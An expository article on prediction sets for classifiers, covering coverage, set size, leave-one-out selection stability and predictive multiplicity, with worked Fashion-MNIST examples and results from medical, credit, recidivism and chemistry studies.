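# Prediction sets for classification: stability, coverage and informativeness

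## Classifiers, label scores and prediction sets

A classifier is a computer program that picks a label for an input from a fixed list, such as a species for a photograph of a plant or a diagnosis for a set of symptoms. It learns to do this from examples that people have already labelled. Most classifiers compute a number for every label on the list and then report only the label with the highest number. A prediction set instead lists all the labels that remain plausible for the input, often one and sometimes several. Statisticians have two fairly separate reasons for wanting such sets. They may want the set to contain the true label at a known rate, or they may want an answer that doesn't flip when the training data change slightly. Large sets make either aim easy to reach, but they are not very useful.

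Sesia (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, compares single labels with prediction sets for eight small photographs. The classifier labels seven correctly and labels a bird as a frog. The prediction sets all contain the true label, including {frog, bird, cat} for the bird. But they contain 2.5 labels on average, and a horse that the classifier labelled correctly gets the set {horse, cat, dog}.

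### From a photograph to a label

*Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) makes a good running example. It contains pictures of 70,000 products from the online shop Zalando, shrunk to 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. The ten labels are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandals, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boots. Zalando's fashion experts gave each product exactly one label, and a second team reviewed their work. The training set has 60,000 pictures and the test set has 10,000.

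A picture, $x$, shows a short-sleeved garment with a few grey dots at the neck that, at this resolution, may or may not be a collar. Producing a label for the picture takes two steps.

In the first step, learning, an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ takes the training data $\mathcal{D} = ((X_1, Y_1), \ldots, (X_n, Y_n))$, where $X_i$ is a picture and $Y_i$ its label, and produces a function $\hat p$. This function assigns any picture $L = 10$ label scores, which are non-negative and sum to one. The score $\hat p_\ell(x)$ estimates the probability that a picture like $x$ has label $\ell$. In *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, Soloff, Barber and Willett (2025) trained a small neural network for this step with five passes over the 60,000 pictures. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the scores for $x$ are 0.46 for shirt, 0.41 for T-shirt/top, 0.07 for pullover, 0.04 for coat,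 0.02 for dress and zero for the rest.

The second is selection, in which a selection rule $s$ turns the ten scores into the output the user sees. The usual rule is the argmax, $\hat y = \operatorname{argmax}_\ell \hat p_\ell(x)$, which reports the label with the highest score. For $x$ that label is "shirt", and the user would have seen the same output if its score had been 0.97.

Soloff and colleagues separate the two stages in this way because the second is open to change on its own. A new selection rule needs no new training. In general the rule gives a prediction set

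$$\hat S(x) = s(\hat p(x)) \subseteq \{1, \ldots, L\},$$

and the argmax is the special case in which the set is always a singleton, meaning a set with one label.

A set with two labels expresses doubt about which label is correct, and does not mean that the garment is both things. *Set-valued classification*, a survey by Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), carefully distinguishes prediction sets from multi-label classification, since the two are easy to confuse. In multi-label classification, an input can have several labels (a Wikipedia article belongs to several categories), and the training data record all of them. With prediction sets, every example still has one label. Sometimes that label is somewhat artificial. One picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, shows a banana, an orange and a Granny Smith apple, but its official label is "banana". For a picture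 like this, a prediction set counts as containing the truth only if it includes the label the annotator happened to choose.

### Top-k and the cumulative cutoff

The simplest way to get a larger set is the top-$k$ rule, which reports the $k$ highest-scoring labels for every input. The ImageNet competition scored its entrants with $k = 5$. Chzhen and colleagues show that if the scores were the true probabilities, no other rule limited to $k$ labels would miss the true label less often. The rule needs only the ranking to be right, not the scores themselves. Its weakness is that $k$ is the same for every input. Top-2 suits the doubtful garment, for which it gives {shirt, T-shirt/top}, but it also adds an unnecessary second label for an ankle boot with a score of 0.97.

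A cumulative cutoff adapts to the input. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, $\hat p_{(1)}(x) \ge \hat p_{(2)}(x) \ge \cdots$, and add labels in that order until their scores sum to at least a cutoff $\tau$:

$$\hat k(x) = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{j=1}^{k} \hat p_{(j)}(x) \ge \tau\Big\}.$$

With $\tau = 0.8$ the garment gets two labels, since 0.46 + 0.41 = 0.87, and the ankle boot gets one. Raising $\tau$ to 0.9 would add the pullover label to the garment's set.

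If the scores equalled the true probabilities, the cutoff would guarantee that the set contains the true label with probability $\tau$ for every input. Chzhen and colleagues show in their survey that, in that case, no rule could give this guarantee with smaller sets on average. But the scores are estimates from a finite sample, and the survey warns that the guarantee often fails in practice.

Soloff and colleagues tried all three rules on the 10,000 test pictures, with the same network behind each:

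| Selection rule | Reports the true label alone | Average number of labels | Set contains the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 87.9% | 1.00 | 87.9% |
| Top-2 | 0% | 2.00 | about 97% |
| Cutoff at 0.8 | 75.6% | 1.25 | about 95% |

The two approximate figures are inferred from another measure in the same experiment, which gives full credit for the true label alone, 0.65 for a pair that contains the true label, and less for larger sets. Top-2 averaged 0.632 on this measure, and 0.632/0.65 is about 0.97. The cutoff rule averaged 0.880, of which 0.756 came from singletons. The remaining 0.124 corresponds to roughly another 19% of the pictures.

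So the cutoff rule gets most of the benefit of top-2 with an average of only a quarter of an extra label per picture, because it adds labels where the scores are close. Its sets also contain the true label far more than 80% of the time, because the first label's score alone passes 0.8 on most pictures, and on the rest the rule has to add whole labels and so overshoots. $\tau$ can be adjusted, but one has to measure the coverage that a given value produces.

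### Coverage, set size and the data behind them

The last column of the table is an estimate of coverage, the probability that the prediction set contains the true label. For a new example $(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1})$ the usual target, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, write it, is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in \hat S(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

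The user chooses the miscoverage level $\alpha$, the share of sets that may miss. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the target coverage is 90%.

This is marginal coverage, an average over all inputs and over the random draw of the data used by the method. Conditional coverage is the same probability for a particular input, $\mathbb{P}(Y_{n+1} \in \hat S(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x)$, or for a particular group of inputs. The two can differ greatly. Each of the ten labels accounts for a tenth of the clothing pictures, so a method whose sets included the true label for every picture except the shirts would have 90% marginal coverage but zero coverage for shirts.

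Set size is the number of labels in the set, $|\hat S(x)|$, and its average over inputs is $\mathbb{E}|\hat S(X)|$. A smaller set is more informative, other things equal.

Labelled examples are divided into training data, test data and, for some methods, calibration data. The model learns to produce label scores from the training data. The test data are used to measure coverage and set size, and should stay untouched until the method is final. Calibration data are used to set a threshold in the selection stage, as is often done in conformal prediction, a family of methods that guarantee marginal coverage. They are kept out of training because a network's scores are usually better on pictures it has trained on than on new ones. With the clothing pictures, one might train on 50,000 and keep 10,000 for calibration.

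A threshold from those 10,000 pictures is only worth something if the next picture resembles them. Conformal prediction expresses this as exchangeability, the assumption that the examples could have come in any order with equal probability. In symbols, $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if

$$(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) \stackrel{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$$

for every permutation $\sigma$, where the sign means "has the same distribution as". Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. So do draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent.

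Sorting the clothing pictures by label breaks the exchangeability assumption. Xiao and colleagues describe storing them this way and leaving the shuffling to the user. Calibrating on the last 10,000 training pictures in such a file would use only 6,000 ankle boots and 4,000 bags, and the resulting threshold would be unreliable for shirts. After a random shuffle, the 60,000 pictures are exchangeable. They are still not independent, because the file has exactly 6,000 shirts and each shirt drawn makes another slightly less likely.

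### Three demands on a prediction set

There are, then, three things one may want. The set should contain the true label, and it should be small. It should also survive retraining: if someone trains the same classifier again on very slightly different data, the new answer should not contradict the old one. (Selection stability, the formal version, limits how often removing one training example gives a set with no label in common with the original.)

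The demand about retraining is the least familiar of these. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick, 2026) examines it for verbal autopsies, in which a classifier assigns a cause of death from an interview with the family because no full autopsy took place. If the reported cause of one death depends on whether another family's interview was in the training data, it partly reflects noise in the sample, and so does any decision based on it.

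Stability, coverage and informativeness are each easy to achieve alone. Reporting all ten labels for every picture gives 100% coverage, and retraining never changes the answer. Soloff and colleagues mention this as the trivial route to stability. Reporting "shirt" for every picture is just as stable and gives the smallest useful set, but it is right only one time in ten. Between these extremes, a fixed list of $k$ labels covers $10k$ percent of the clothing pictures and never changes, so nine labels give 90% coverage and perfect stability without examining any pictures.

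Coverage with small sets is the only pair of these properties that a constant answer cannot achieve. The 87.9% coverage with one label in the table's argmax row required a trained network, and training introduces sensitivity to individual examples. High coverage or perfect stability therefore means little without the corresponding set size.

### Where the ideas came from

The oldest alternative to forcing a classifier to answer is to let it abstain, which Chow proposed in 1957. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the best rule for abstaining and described how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates this rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed loss for abstaining. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0.3 for an abstention, the classifier should answer only when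 the top label has a probability of at least 0.7, so the doubtful garment would get no label. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016), point out that one can read an abstention as a prediction set containing every label. That set discards a good deal of information, since the garment's scores rule out sandals quite firmly.

Grycko wrote about decision rules that return a set of labels in 1993. A few years later Ha minimised the error rate plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the average set size. The solution, which Chzhen and colleagues reproduce, is to report every label whose probability is at least $\lambda$, because adding a label with probability $p$ lowers the chance of a miss by $p$ and raises the penalty by $\lambda$. Conformal prediction developed over the same period. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper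 by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, with the version that uses separate calibration data following in 2002 and the first book, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, in 2005. Its distinctive contribution was a coverage guarantee that holds for any model, however poor, as long as the data are exchangeable.

Bousquet and Elisseeff showed in 2002 that if a learning algorithm is stable, meaning that its output changes little when its training data change a little, one can bound its error on new data. Their theory concerns numerical outputs, so for a classifier it applies to the label scores but not to the label itself. Soloff and colleagues extended the idea to reported labels and sets of labels in work that first appeared in 2024. Edelhertz and colleagues also distinguish the stability of scores from the stability of labels, and argue that in classification the latter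 is usually what matters, because people act on the label.

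## Why a predicted label can change when one training example is removed

One way to test whether a predicted label is stable is to remove one training example, retrain with everything else unchanged, and compare the two predicted labels for the same input. The theory of stability usually starts from this leave-one-out comparison. A classifier's predicted label can change even when its label scores barely change.

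### Stability of scores and stability of labels

Let $\mathcal{D}^{\setminus i}$ be the training data without example $i$, and let $\hat p^{\setminus i}$ be the function that the algorithm learns from it. An input $x$ then has one vector of label scores from the full data, $\hat p(x)$, and $n$ others, $\hat p^{\setminus i}(x)$, one for each removed example. The distance between two score vectors is the Euclidean distance, $\|v-w\| = \sqrt{\sum_\ell (v_\ell - w_\ell)^2}$, which lies between 0 and $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$.

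Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Stability via resampling*, define tail stability for algorithms with many kinds of output. For label scores, a learning algorithm has tail stability $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ at sample size $n$ if, for every data set of $n$ examples and every test input $x$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big\{\|\hat p(x) - \hat p^{\setminus i}(x)\| \ge \varepsilon\big\} \le \delta.$$

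The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so the left side is the share of removals that move the scores by at least $\varepsilon$. With 60,000 clothing pictures, tail stability $(0.05, 0.01)$ means that, for any one input, at most 600 of the pictures can move the scores by 0.05 or more when removed. A bound on the average squared distance also limits this share. If that average is at most $\beta^2$, then at most a share $\beta^2/\varepsilon^2$ of the removals can move the scores by $\varepsilon$ or more.

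Selection stability is the counterpart for reported sets. In the definition by Soloff and colleagues, a classification algorithm has selection stability $\delta$ at sample size $n$ if, again for every data set and every test input,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big\{\hat S \cap \hat S^{\setminus i} = \varnothing\big\} \le \delta,$$

where $\hat S$ is the set that the algorithm reports for $x$ after training on all the data, and $\hat S^{\setminus i}$ is the set it reports after training without example $i$. A removal counts against the algorithm only if the two sets have no label in common. In both definitions a smaller $\delta$ means more stability.

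Stability must hold for every data set, which is a strong requirement. Soloff and colleagues impose it because they want to certify a method without looking at the particular data. They assume nothing about where the examples came from, so the examples need not be independent or even exchangeable. A single data set is therefore enough to show that a method is unstable. Stability must also hold for every test input, not just on average, so stable predictions for a thousand clear ankle boots can't make up for an unstable prediction for one ambiguous garment.

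The remaining average is over the removed example. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, contrast it with a worst-case version, which takes the maximum over $i$ instead. They consider the worst case too strict for many purposes, because it requires stability even when the most influential example is removed. For instance, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the most similar training picture, so at most one removal in 60,000 can change the label, yet the worst-case version counts even one change as complete failure.

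The average version is often sufficient in practice. If the data are exchangeable and the algorithm ignores their order, it implies that removing any given example has probability at most $\delta$ of changing a new input's scores by more than $\varepsilon$. It doesn't limit how much the removed example's own scores change, and these may depend heavily on whether the example was in the training data.

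### From stable scores to an unstable label

One might expect stable scores to give a stable label. They don't, for the following reason:

1. The argmax is discontinuous at ties. Where two labels share the top score, an arbitrarily small change in one direction makes one of them the answer, and a small change in the other direction makes it the other.
2. Removing a training example usually moves the scores a little, even when the learning algorithm is very stable.
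3. If the top two scores for some input are closer together than this movement, the removal can reverse their order. A bound on the movement doesn't prevent this unless the bound is zero, since the gap between the scores can always be smaller.

Take a classifier with only three labels: shirt, T-shirt/top and pullover. Trained on all the data, it gives a picture the scores $(0.41, 0.39, 0.20)$. Without one particular training example the scores are $(0.395, 0.405, 0.20)$. The distance between the two vectors is

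$$\sqrt{(-0.015)^2 + 0.015^2 + 0^2} \approx 0.021,$$

or 1.5% of the largest possible distance. The argmax nevertheless goes from "shirt" to "T-shirt/top", and as sets $\{\text{shirt}\}$ and $\{\text{T-shirt/top}\}$ have nothing in common. Under tail stability with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ this removal wouldn't count at all. Under selection stability it counts in full.

The label can also stay the same when the scores change a lot. A move from $(0.41, 0.39, 0.20)$ to $(0.80, 0.10, 0.10)$ is more than twenty times as long as the earlier one, but the predicted label is "shirt" both times. If the scores move by a distance $d$, the difference between any two of them changes by at most $\sqrt 2\, d$, so the label cannot change if the top score leads the second by more than that. In the earlier move, the lead was 0.02 and $\sqrt 2\, d$ was 0.03, so the label could change. The doubtful garment of the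 previous section, with 0.46 for shirt and 0.41 for T-shirt/top, would keep its label under any movement shorter than about 0.035.

Even extremely stable scores don't prevent the predicted label from changing when one training example is removed. For example, a deliberately crude classifier could ignore the picture and score each label by its share of the training data. With 60,000 examples, removing one can't move these scores by more than 0.000024, whatever the data. But Fashion-MNIST has exactly 6,000 training pictures per label, so all ten scores tie at 0.1. If ties go to the first label on the list, the classifier predicts "T-shirt/top" for every picture. Removing any one of the T-shirt pictures, which account for one in ten possible removals, changes every prediction to "trouser".

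Replacing the argmax with another single-label rule would not solve the problem. Soloff and colleagues call a selection rule $\varepsilon$-compatible if any two score vectors less than $\varepsilon$ apart give sets that share a label. Such a rule turns tail stability $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ into selection stability $\delta$, because only removals that move the scores by at least $\varepsilon$ can then produce sets with no label in common. An $\varepsilon$-compatible rule that makes any use of the scores must sometimes report more than one label. If a rule always reports exactly one label and gives two score vectors different labels, the label must change somewhere on the straight line between them. The scores just before and just after that change can be arbitrarily close, so the rule is not $\varepsilon$-compatible.

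Soloff and colleagues describe selection stability as a minimal requirement, and it is indeed weak. They read a prediction set as the claim that the true label is somewhere in it, so two sets contradict each other only if they are disjoint. For example, $\{\text{shirt}, \text{coat}, \text{dress}\}$ and $\{\text{shirt}, \text{pullover}\}$ count as consistent, although they differ in most of their labels. Stricter measures of agreement would penalise the difference. An ordinary classifier, however, outputs a single label, and two single-label sets overlap only if they are identical. It therefore cannot partly agree with its retrained version, which is why it can fail even this weak requirement.

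### When the scores themselves are unstable

The second premise, that removing one training example changes the scores slightly, does not hold for every algorithm. Most removals don't change a nearest-neighbour classifier's scores at all, and some can change a neural network's scores more than slightly.

*Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021) reports experiments on credit records, census data on income, brain recordings, clothing pictures and pairs of faces. For each data set, the researchers trained a neural network, then retrained it up to 100 times, leaving out a different example each time. The share of inputs whose label changed in at least one of these runs was about 7% for the credit records, 10% for incomes and 77% for the face pairs. Because a single change was enough for an input to count, these figures are higher than the average that selection stability uses.

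The researchers also trained linear models, which behaved much as expected from the argument about near-ties. On every data set except the clothing pictures, the inputs whose labels changed had top scores within 0.1 of 0.5. With neural networks, by contrast, a substantial share of the affected inputs had top scores above 0.9 on most data sets. In the income data, one network predicted with a score of 0.87 that a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a degree earned more than $50,000. It predicted the opposite when it was retrained without one example, a 39-year-old man in service work who had left school after 11th grade. Removing him changed 603 predictions in all.

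Removing one training example can flip a predicted label in two ways. When the top scores are nearly tied, a tiny change in the scores is enough. More stable learning makes these flips rarer but does not rule them out. A label with a clear lead can also flip, but only if the scores change a lot, and changing only the rule that selects a label from the scores would do little to prevent that.

### Accuracy, calibration, altered inputs and random seeds

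Stability and accuracy are different properties, and a classifier can have either without the other. A classifier that always gives the same label is stable but mostly wrong. In the face experiment, about 12% of the predictions changed between data sets that differed in one image, but accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, because labels that become wrong can offset labels that become right. Across the data sets in *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, higher accuracy did not go with fewer changes. The credit network was right 75% of the time and the face network 87%, yet far more of the face predictions were unstable. A smaller drop in accuracy between training data and new data did not go with fewer changes either. The drop was about 25 percentage points for the credit network and only about 3 for the income network, but the income network had slightly more unstable predictions.

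A classifier is calibrated if its scores match frequencies, so that 40% of the pictures given a score of 0.4 for shirt are shirts. The crude classifier above is perfectly calibrated on the clothing pictures, since it gives every label a score of 0.1 and a tenth of the pictures have each label. Its answer still depends on which training picture is missing. Well-calibrated scores of 0.41 and 0.39 accurately show that two labels are almost equally likely, but the argmax keeps only the label with the higher score.

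A predicted label can also change when the trained model stays the same but someone alters the input. This is a different problem, and methods that help with it need not help when the training data changes. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* tests adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small, deliberately harmful changes. On most of the data sets, adversarial training roughly doubled the share of inputs whose label depended on a single training example. Randomized smoothing, which averages a trained model's output over noisy copies of the input, made little difference.

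Changing the random seed can also change predicted labels, which makes the effect of removing an example harder to isolate. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. For randomized algorithms, Soloff and colleagues use the same seed with and without example $i$, and replace the indicator in each definition with a probability over seeds. The experiments on neural networks likewise kept the starting weights fixed and switched off randomness in the graphics processors. The face experiment still had one source of randomness, because training drew pairs of faces at random. In a smaller version with fixed pairs, about 69% of the inputs still changed label in at least one of 25 sampled removals, though that network was only 76% accurate.

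Even with the same seed, two training runs may differ by more than the missing example, since shuffling 59,999 pictures can give quite a different order from shuffling 60,000. Averaging over many seeds gives a better estimate but takes a lot of computation. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), estimating the effect of one example to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ trained models, so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many.

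### Objections to the argument

Near-ties seem to be rare for some classifiers. In Edelhertz and colleagues' tests on verbal autopsies, several ordinary classifiers had average leave-one-out instability close to zero. A decision tree averaged 0.002, so removing a random training example changed the reported cause for an average of three or four of the 1,726 deaths in the test set. But this average doesn't show whether the changes are spread over all the deaths or affect the same three or four every time. On the clothing pictures, Soloff and colleagues found at least one test picture whose label changed after every one of 500 sampled removals.

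With limited data, such tests alone cannot certify that an algorithm is stable, according to earlier proofs cited in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (Barber and Samworth, 2026). Near-ties may well be rare in a given application, but a guarantee of stability has to come from how the method is constructed. For neural networks, the rarity of near-ties would be weak reassurance, because predicted labels can flip even when the scores are confident.

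A better objection is that either label is defensible at a near-tie. In the three-label example, the estimated error probability is 0.59 for "shirt" and 0.61 for "T-shirt/top". After the removal, these become 0.605 and 0.595. By the model's scores, reporting the wrong one of the two lowers expected accuracy by at most 0.02, so someone who cares only about average accuracy has little reason to object to the change in label.

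A label that changes when one training example is removed matters more when a serious decision depends on it. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* gives the examples of a loan applicant whose approval depends on whether an unrelated person's record was in the training data, and a police face match that appears or disappears depending on whether someone else's photograph was. In the paper's experiment, the match score for one pair of clearly different people went from 0.84 to 0.07, so this was not a near-tie. Both kinds of decision require a reason, and the presence of a stranger's record isn't one. The paper accepts that arbitrary predictions may be harmless where little depends on them. If both labels are defensible, that is a reason to report both.

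Reporting the scores gives the user more information than a single label does. If the learning algorithm has good tail stability, the scores will also be nearly the same after retraining. Soloff and colleagues note that this stability also holds for any loss that changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the output. The number of wrong labels is not such a loss, since it jumps from 0 to 1 when the label changes. A doctor or a loan officer eventually has to act, and choosing the option with the highest score is the same as applying the argmax. Scores are therefore the better report for users who can work with probabilities directly, but they don't stabilise a choice between discrete options, and they don't help when the scores themselves are unstable.

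Edelhertz and colleagues call removing only one example "an arbitrary choice" and also tried larger disturbances. When they retrained the decision tree on bootstrap samples, its average instability rose from 0.002 to 0.317. A bootstrap sample of 60,000 draws with replacement from 60,000 examples, for instance, leaves out about 37% of them. Passing the leave-one-out test is therefore no reason to expect the same labels from a model trained on next year's data.

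The main reason to study the removal of a single example is that it is the smallest possible deletion from a data set, so contradictory predictions before and after it are hard to excuse. Barber and Samworth also list results in which stability under deletion or resampling is enough to guarantee that performance carries over to new data, or that error estimates from cross-validation converge. Their own framework allows other disturbances, such as corrupting part of the data.

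Tail stability also limits the effect of deleting several random examples. If it holds with the same $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ at each sample size, deleting $k$ random examples one after another moves the scores by $k\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $k\delta$. Overlap between prediction sets has no similar guarantee, because sets that overlap after each single deletion may not overlap after several. For example, $\{\text{shirt}\}$ overlaps $\{\text{shirt}, \text{coat}\}$, which overlaps $\{\text{coat}\}$, but $\{\text{shirt}\}$ and $\{\text{coat}\}$ share no label.

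Another approach measures how much the training data must change before a given prediction flips. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) presents algorithms that search for the smallest set of examples whose removal flips a prediction. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) changed training labels instead of deleting examples. For two-label models with a convex loss, they found that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points could always flip a prediction. Both papers search for the most damaging change, so they don't show how often a random change would flip a prediction. Yang and colleagues also found that the number of points needed was correlated with the predicted probability but not determined by it, so two predictions with the same probability can differ in how much of the training data they depend on.

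## How often equally accurate models disagree about the same case

Retraining a classifier with a new random seed, a new sample or recent data added to the old can change its predicted labels for many inputs while barely changing its accuracy. Developers retrain in these ways more often than with exactly one example removed, which they rarely do.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give different labels to the same input. Such models belong to a Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest achievable loss. The name comes from Kurosawa's film, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. Nobody can list all the neural networks in such a set, so researchers train a few dozen and treat them as a sample.

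For two models $h$ and $h'$ and $m$ test inputs, the pairwise disagreement is the share of inputs to which they give different labels:

$$C(h, h') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{h(x_i) \ne h'(x_i)\}.$$

When $h'$ is an updated version of $h$, practitioners call this share churn. It is hard to estimate from accuracy alone. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two models with 90% and 91% accuracy. They disagree on 1% of inputs if the second model only corrects mistakes of the first, and on 19% if they never make a mistake on the same input.

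*Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and Calmon, 2022) discusses a measure called ambiguity, which is the share of inputs on which at least two models in the collection disagree. Ambiguity can be much larger than the disagreement between any two models. For example, if each of 50 models errs on a different 1% of the inputs, any two of them disagree on 2%, but the ambiguity is 50%.

### Changing only the random seed

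Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 neural networks to classify medical images: abdominal CT scans, blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays. For the main experiment, they took four network designs already trained on ImageNet, gave each a new last layer with random starting weights, and trained the whole network on one of the five data sets. They repeated this 50 times for each of the 20 combinations of design and data set, changing only those starting weights.

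Of these 1,000 networks, only two were significantly less accurate than the best one in their group. But the test was lenient because it checks only whether the confidence intervals for the accuracies overlap. With just 156 ultrasound images in the test set, it cannot distinguish 79% accuracy from 90%. A more sensitive test, which compares two networks image by image, distinguished many more of them. Among the ConvNeXt networks for CT scans, only 12% of the others were indistinguishable from the best one on the test data. Some of the "equally accurate" networks were therefore just too close to distinguish on a small test set. Choosing the network with the best validation accuracy would not have helped much, because validation accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly.

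The share of images that received conflicting labels ranged from 1.2%, for blood cells with ConvNeXt, to 50%, for breast ultrasounds with EfficientNetB2. This share is the ambiguity, which counts an image even if only one of the 50 networks labels it differently. Two randomly chosen networks disagreed on only 0.4% of the blood cells and 10.6% of the ultrasounds. Ambiguity is the right measure for a patient who asks whether any of the 50 networks would have given a different diagnosis, while the disagreement between two networks is more useful to a hospital that wants to know what would have happened with one other seed.

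The remaining 500 networks were small and large versions of EfficientNet, with 5.3 and 19.5 million parameters. On retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, the larger version was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 and 12.8 points. The reported totals imply that about 22% of the ultrasounds went from disputed to unanimous, while 9% went the other way. On the other three data sets, neither accuracy nor agreement changed much. Earlier theory had instead suggested that larger models would disagree more, because flexible models vary more.

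### Different scoring rules for the same prisoners

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that models disagreed fairly mildly about the same cases, though they differed much more in how they worked. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo assembled data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and searched for alternative models, each a simple scoring system that adds up points for facts such as education and age at first offence. They kept 78 models with nearly the lowest loss on the training data and similar gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

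Two randomly chosen models agreed 91% of the time on the 1,881 people released in 2019, and all 78 models gave the same label to nearly 70% of them. Most disagreements were about people close to the threshold, even though the models gave quite different numbers of points for the same facts.

Singh and Castillo proved that two models chosen at random from a large set with an average error rate of $L$ can disagree on up to about $2L(1-L)$ of the cases. The models at the start of their search had an error rate of roughly 35% on the test data, which would allow 46% disagreement, but Singh and Castillo observed only 9%. They acknowledge that their requirements, such as never letting a risk factor lower a score, may have made the models more alike. Equally accurate models without such restrictions might disagree more.

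### New training data and routine updates

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, varied the training data rather than the random seed. For each of nine two-label chemistry problems, such as predicting whether a molecule can enter the brain, they trained ten small neural networks, each on its own bootstrap sample, and compared all 45 pairs. The problems had between 304 and 4,658 training examples. The accuracies of two networks differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but their predicted labels differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples. In the three problems with the most unequal labels, networks disagreed two to four times as often on examples with the rarer label as on the rest.

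Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the effect of the training sample from that of the random seed. They simulated patients with known risks and retrained each model 100 times, either on new samples of 500 patients or on one fixed sample with new seeds. For patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the middle 95% of a two-layer network's estimates spanned 49 percentage points with new samples and 14 points with new seeds alone. The span was more than three times as wide with new samples, although Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable. Logistic regression, a much simpler model, was about as accurate as the network. Its estimates spanned 26 points with new samples and didn't change with new seeds, because the fitting procedure involved no randomness. So a more flexible model can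 be less stable even when it is no more accurate. With ten times as much training data, the spans under new samples fell to 15 points for the network and 8 for logistic regression.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues simulated routine model updates with data on incomes, credit and mortgages. They trained the old network on a random 95% of the data for the small update and on half for the large one, and trained the new network on all of it. For standard networks, the small update changed 2.8%, 2.9% and 0.7% of the predictions on the three data sets, and the large one changed 5.8%, 5.0% and 4.2%. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a model ranks cases, was about 0.89 throughout. Retraining the old network with other random seeds had already identified 73% to 85% of the predictions that the small update later changed, so a developer can find many of the fragile predictions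 before new data arrive.

These experiments provide very little evidence about the effect of removing one example. Two bootstrap samples share only about 40% of the original examples, and even the small update added 5% of the data. Suppose 1,000 examples are removed one at a time, with everything else fixed, and the first and last models disagree on 3% of inputs. The disagreements between successive models must then add up to at least 3%, which guarantees an average of only 0.003% per step. Changing the seed is no substitute for removing an example, because the logistic regression above depends on the data but not on the seed. All of these studies also average over the test inputs of particular data sets, whereas selection stability must hold for every data set and every input.

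### Disagreement and the error rate

Independently trained networks sometimes disagree with one another about as often as each of them is wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues take this relation from Jiang and colleagues (2021). It holds when the networks are calibrated as a group. For example, among tumours that 80% of the networks call malignant, 80% are malignant.

The reason is a short calculation. Let $q_\ell(x)$ be the share of networks that give input $x$ the label $\ell$. Two randomly chosen networks agree on $x$ with probability $\sum_\ell q_\ell(x)^2$. If the true labels of such inputs occur in the same proportions, a randomly chosen network is also right with probability $\sum_\ell q_\ell(x)^2$. Disagreement and error are then both

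$$1 - \sum_\ell q_\ell(x)^2.$$

For the tumours this is $1 - 0.8^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.32$.

The measurements show how far real models depart from this:

| Study and task | Change between the models | Pairwise disagreement | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfisch and colleagues, breast ultrasounds (EfficientNetB2) | Seed | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Lockfisch and colleagues, blood cells (ConvNeXt) | Seed | 0.4% | 0.8% |
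| Lockfisch and colleagues, chest X-rays (EfficientNetB2) | Seed | 2.7% | over 16% |
| Prastalo and Jablonka, entry into the brain | Training sample | 8.0% | 13.3% |
| Prastalo and Jablonka, heat stability of porous materials | Training sample | 21.8% | 28.2% |
| Singh and Castillo, reoffending | Scoring rule | 9% | about 35% |

For the ultrasounds, the rate of disagreement was close to the error rate. In the nine chemistry problems, it was between about half and three-quarters of the error rate. For the X-rays and the prisoners it was far lower, because the models mostly made the same mistakes. This makes sense for reoffending, which depends on many things that happen after release and so aren't in a prison record. A low rate of disagreement is therefore poor evidence that a model is accurate.

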